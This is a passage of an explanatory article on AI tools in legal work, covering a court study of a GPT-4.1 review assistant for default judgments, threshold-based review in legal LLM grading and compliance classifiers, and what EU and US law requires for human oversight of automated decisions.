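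Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case and have to verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. The case files in the study averaged about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds per page. At this pace, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours a year. The research assistants who checked cases for the study took 14.1 minutes per case, which would come to about 7,000 hours a year for the same caseload.

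The researchers audited 188 cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts had won default judgments. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. The 4% represents only seven or eight cases, so the true share could plausibly be about 2% to 8%. The labels also come from law students, who followed guidelines written with the court. For each requirement, the researchers took the majority view of three students.

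The researchers then built the Default Assistant, which helps staff check seven requirements. For each part of a requirement, it works as follows:

1. A search component retrieves the most relevant pages of the case file.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the passages and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. A program looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it cannot find.
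4. The model uses the remaining evidence to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with citations that open the original page.

If the evidence is inadequate, the assistant flags the requirement as "not satisfied". This resembles abstention because it draws attention to doubtful cases, but the assistant still recommends one of two answers every time, and it shows no confidence score. A person reviews each recommendation and decides every case.

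The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each. A random half had the assistant. The table covers the 204 case reviews analysed in each group, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
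| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | About 144 | About 76 |

The counts are a better guide than accuracy here because defects are rare. A reviewer who marked every requirement as satisfied would also have been right 94% of the time but would have found no defects. The assistant helped mainly by halving the number of wrong rejections. Students who used it also found somewhat more of the defects, and most of that gain came from one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than the original complaint did. They found slightly fewer defects in the debtor's address.

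The assistant alone was right 93% of the time. Students using it were about one percentage point more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes, but for most requirements they also accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly. This over-reliance reduced accuracy by less than the assistant improved it.

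More time and a checklist may help as much as the assistant does. The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit list of requirements. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of the 11 cases with a defect that should have prevented judgment, and students with it rejected 9. In a sample of 92 real requests, six had such a defect, but the court had rejected none on these grounds. The students were also much more willing to reject cases, and those without the assistant rejected 18% of the cases that had no such defect. A court could test a checklist and longer reviews without buying any software.

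The study was short, and court staff have more experience than students. Staff who use the assistant for months may come to trust it too much or too little. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should provide better evidence.

With a real reject option, a classifier could accept, for example, half of the 30,000 requests without human review. Attorneys could then spend the same 2,000 hours on the other half, or eight minutes per request. But if 1% of the accepted requests had a defect that should have prevented judgment, 150 people a year would lose their cases without anyone having looked at the evidence. With the assistant, a person still sees every file, but reviews can become more thorough only to the extent that the software saves time.

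### Thresholds and rejection rates in practice

Few legal organisations appear to publish the thresholds they use. Automated docketing, in which software labels a court's incoming filings and enters them in the case record, would suit a reject option because clerks can handle whatever the software rejects. But courts do not appear to have published thresholds, rejection rates and measured errors together for these systems, and the available figures come from developers' tests.

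The legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services offer one example. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, describe a language model that grades another model's answers to questions about contracts. The grader splits each answer into separate statements and marks them as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also lists important points that the answer left out. From these marks it calculates two scores between 0 and 1:

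correctness = correct statements / (correct + incorrect statements)

relevance = an F1 score that falls with irrelevant statements and with omissions

An answer needs no human review if its correctness is 1 and its relevance is at least 0.80 for the company's own contracts or 0.85 for a public dataset. Enguehard and colleagues estimate that this rule would save up to 50% of review time on the company's contracts and up to 30% on the public dataset.

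Thresholds can save time and still leave wrong answers unreviewed. On the company's contracts, the grader's correctness score agreed with a lawyer's 95% of the time, but typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct anyway. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.26, which suggests that the grader often misses wrong answers. The correlation was 0.70 on the public dataset, to which the researchers had added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers. A firm that wants to use such thresholds should have lawyers check a sample of the unreviewed answers, particularly those from its own contracts.

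Atri's compliance system sets two thresholds on one score. It labels clauses below the lower threshold "not compliant" and those above the upper one "compliant", and sends the rest to a person. Atri stresses that the same inputs always produce the same decisions, so a regulator or an opposing expert can rerun the system and check them. This helps in a dispute, although the decisions can still be wrong.

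An office could also use a simpler policy, sending every "compliant" label to a person and accepting the rest. In Atri's figures, the classifier at its best setting found about 98% of the clauses that showed compliance, with an F1 score of about 0.30. This implies that only about 18% of the clauses it labelled "compliant" showed compliance. In 10,000 clauses, 60 of which show compliance, it would pick out about 330 and miss one. The office would therefore review about 330 clauses, a rejection rate of just over 3%.

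### What the law requires

The main European and American rules on automated legal decisions require human oversight, human intervention or verification, which an office can provide even if its classifier always answers. None of them requires a reject option.

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III. These include systems that help a court or other judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. They also include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. A private law firm's research tool would not normally fall into either category. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027.

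A use on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example, so many docketing classifiers will probably be exempt. The case for exemption is weaker for a classifier that determines which applications a judge sees urgently, since a wrong label could do serious harm. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

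Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Michigan's investigators had to follow the computer's rules, so they would be unlikely to have met that standard.

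Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. It does not mention coverage or selective risk, so a provider might report only the accuracy at full coverage. Abstention would be a sensible way to meet these duties, because it shows the overseer which documents to review, but a provider can choose other ways.

The AI Act might not cover a system like MiDAS. According to its preamble, the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exclusion, because it applies to automated processing of personal data in general.

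Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Safeguards apply to all three, and for contracts and consent they include at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's own view and to contest the decision.

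A reject option does not by itself satisfy this article. Suppose a benefits agency's classifier denies 700 claims with high confidence and sends 300 uncertain ones to staff. Staff decide those 300, but the 700 denials are still solely automated. The agency needs either a legal basis for those denials or a person who genuinely decides them. It could also let the classifier approve claims automatically and send every proposed denial to staff.

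Courts have read Article 22 broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a credit agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a legal classifier whose labels an official almost always follows. Also in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

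In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach it. For a classifier with a reject option, a full explanation would probably have to include why the system did not send the case to a person.

American rules vary by task. For unemployment fraud, the US Department of Labor told Michigan in September 2015 that every finding required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. These rules go further than a reject option because they prohibit automatic findings of fraud at any level of confidence.

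Court rules on AI mostly concern verification. The state rules mentioned earlier require lawyers to check the authorities they cite, however confident the software is. California's Rule 10.430 requires any court that allows its staff to use generative AI to adopt a policy under which they must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors. The rule sets no minimum time for this check, and in Los Angeles four minutes per case was not enough to catch the defects the audit found.
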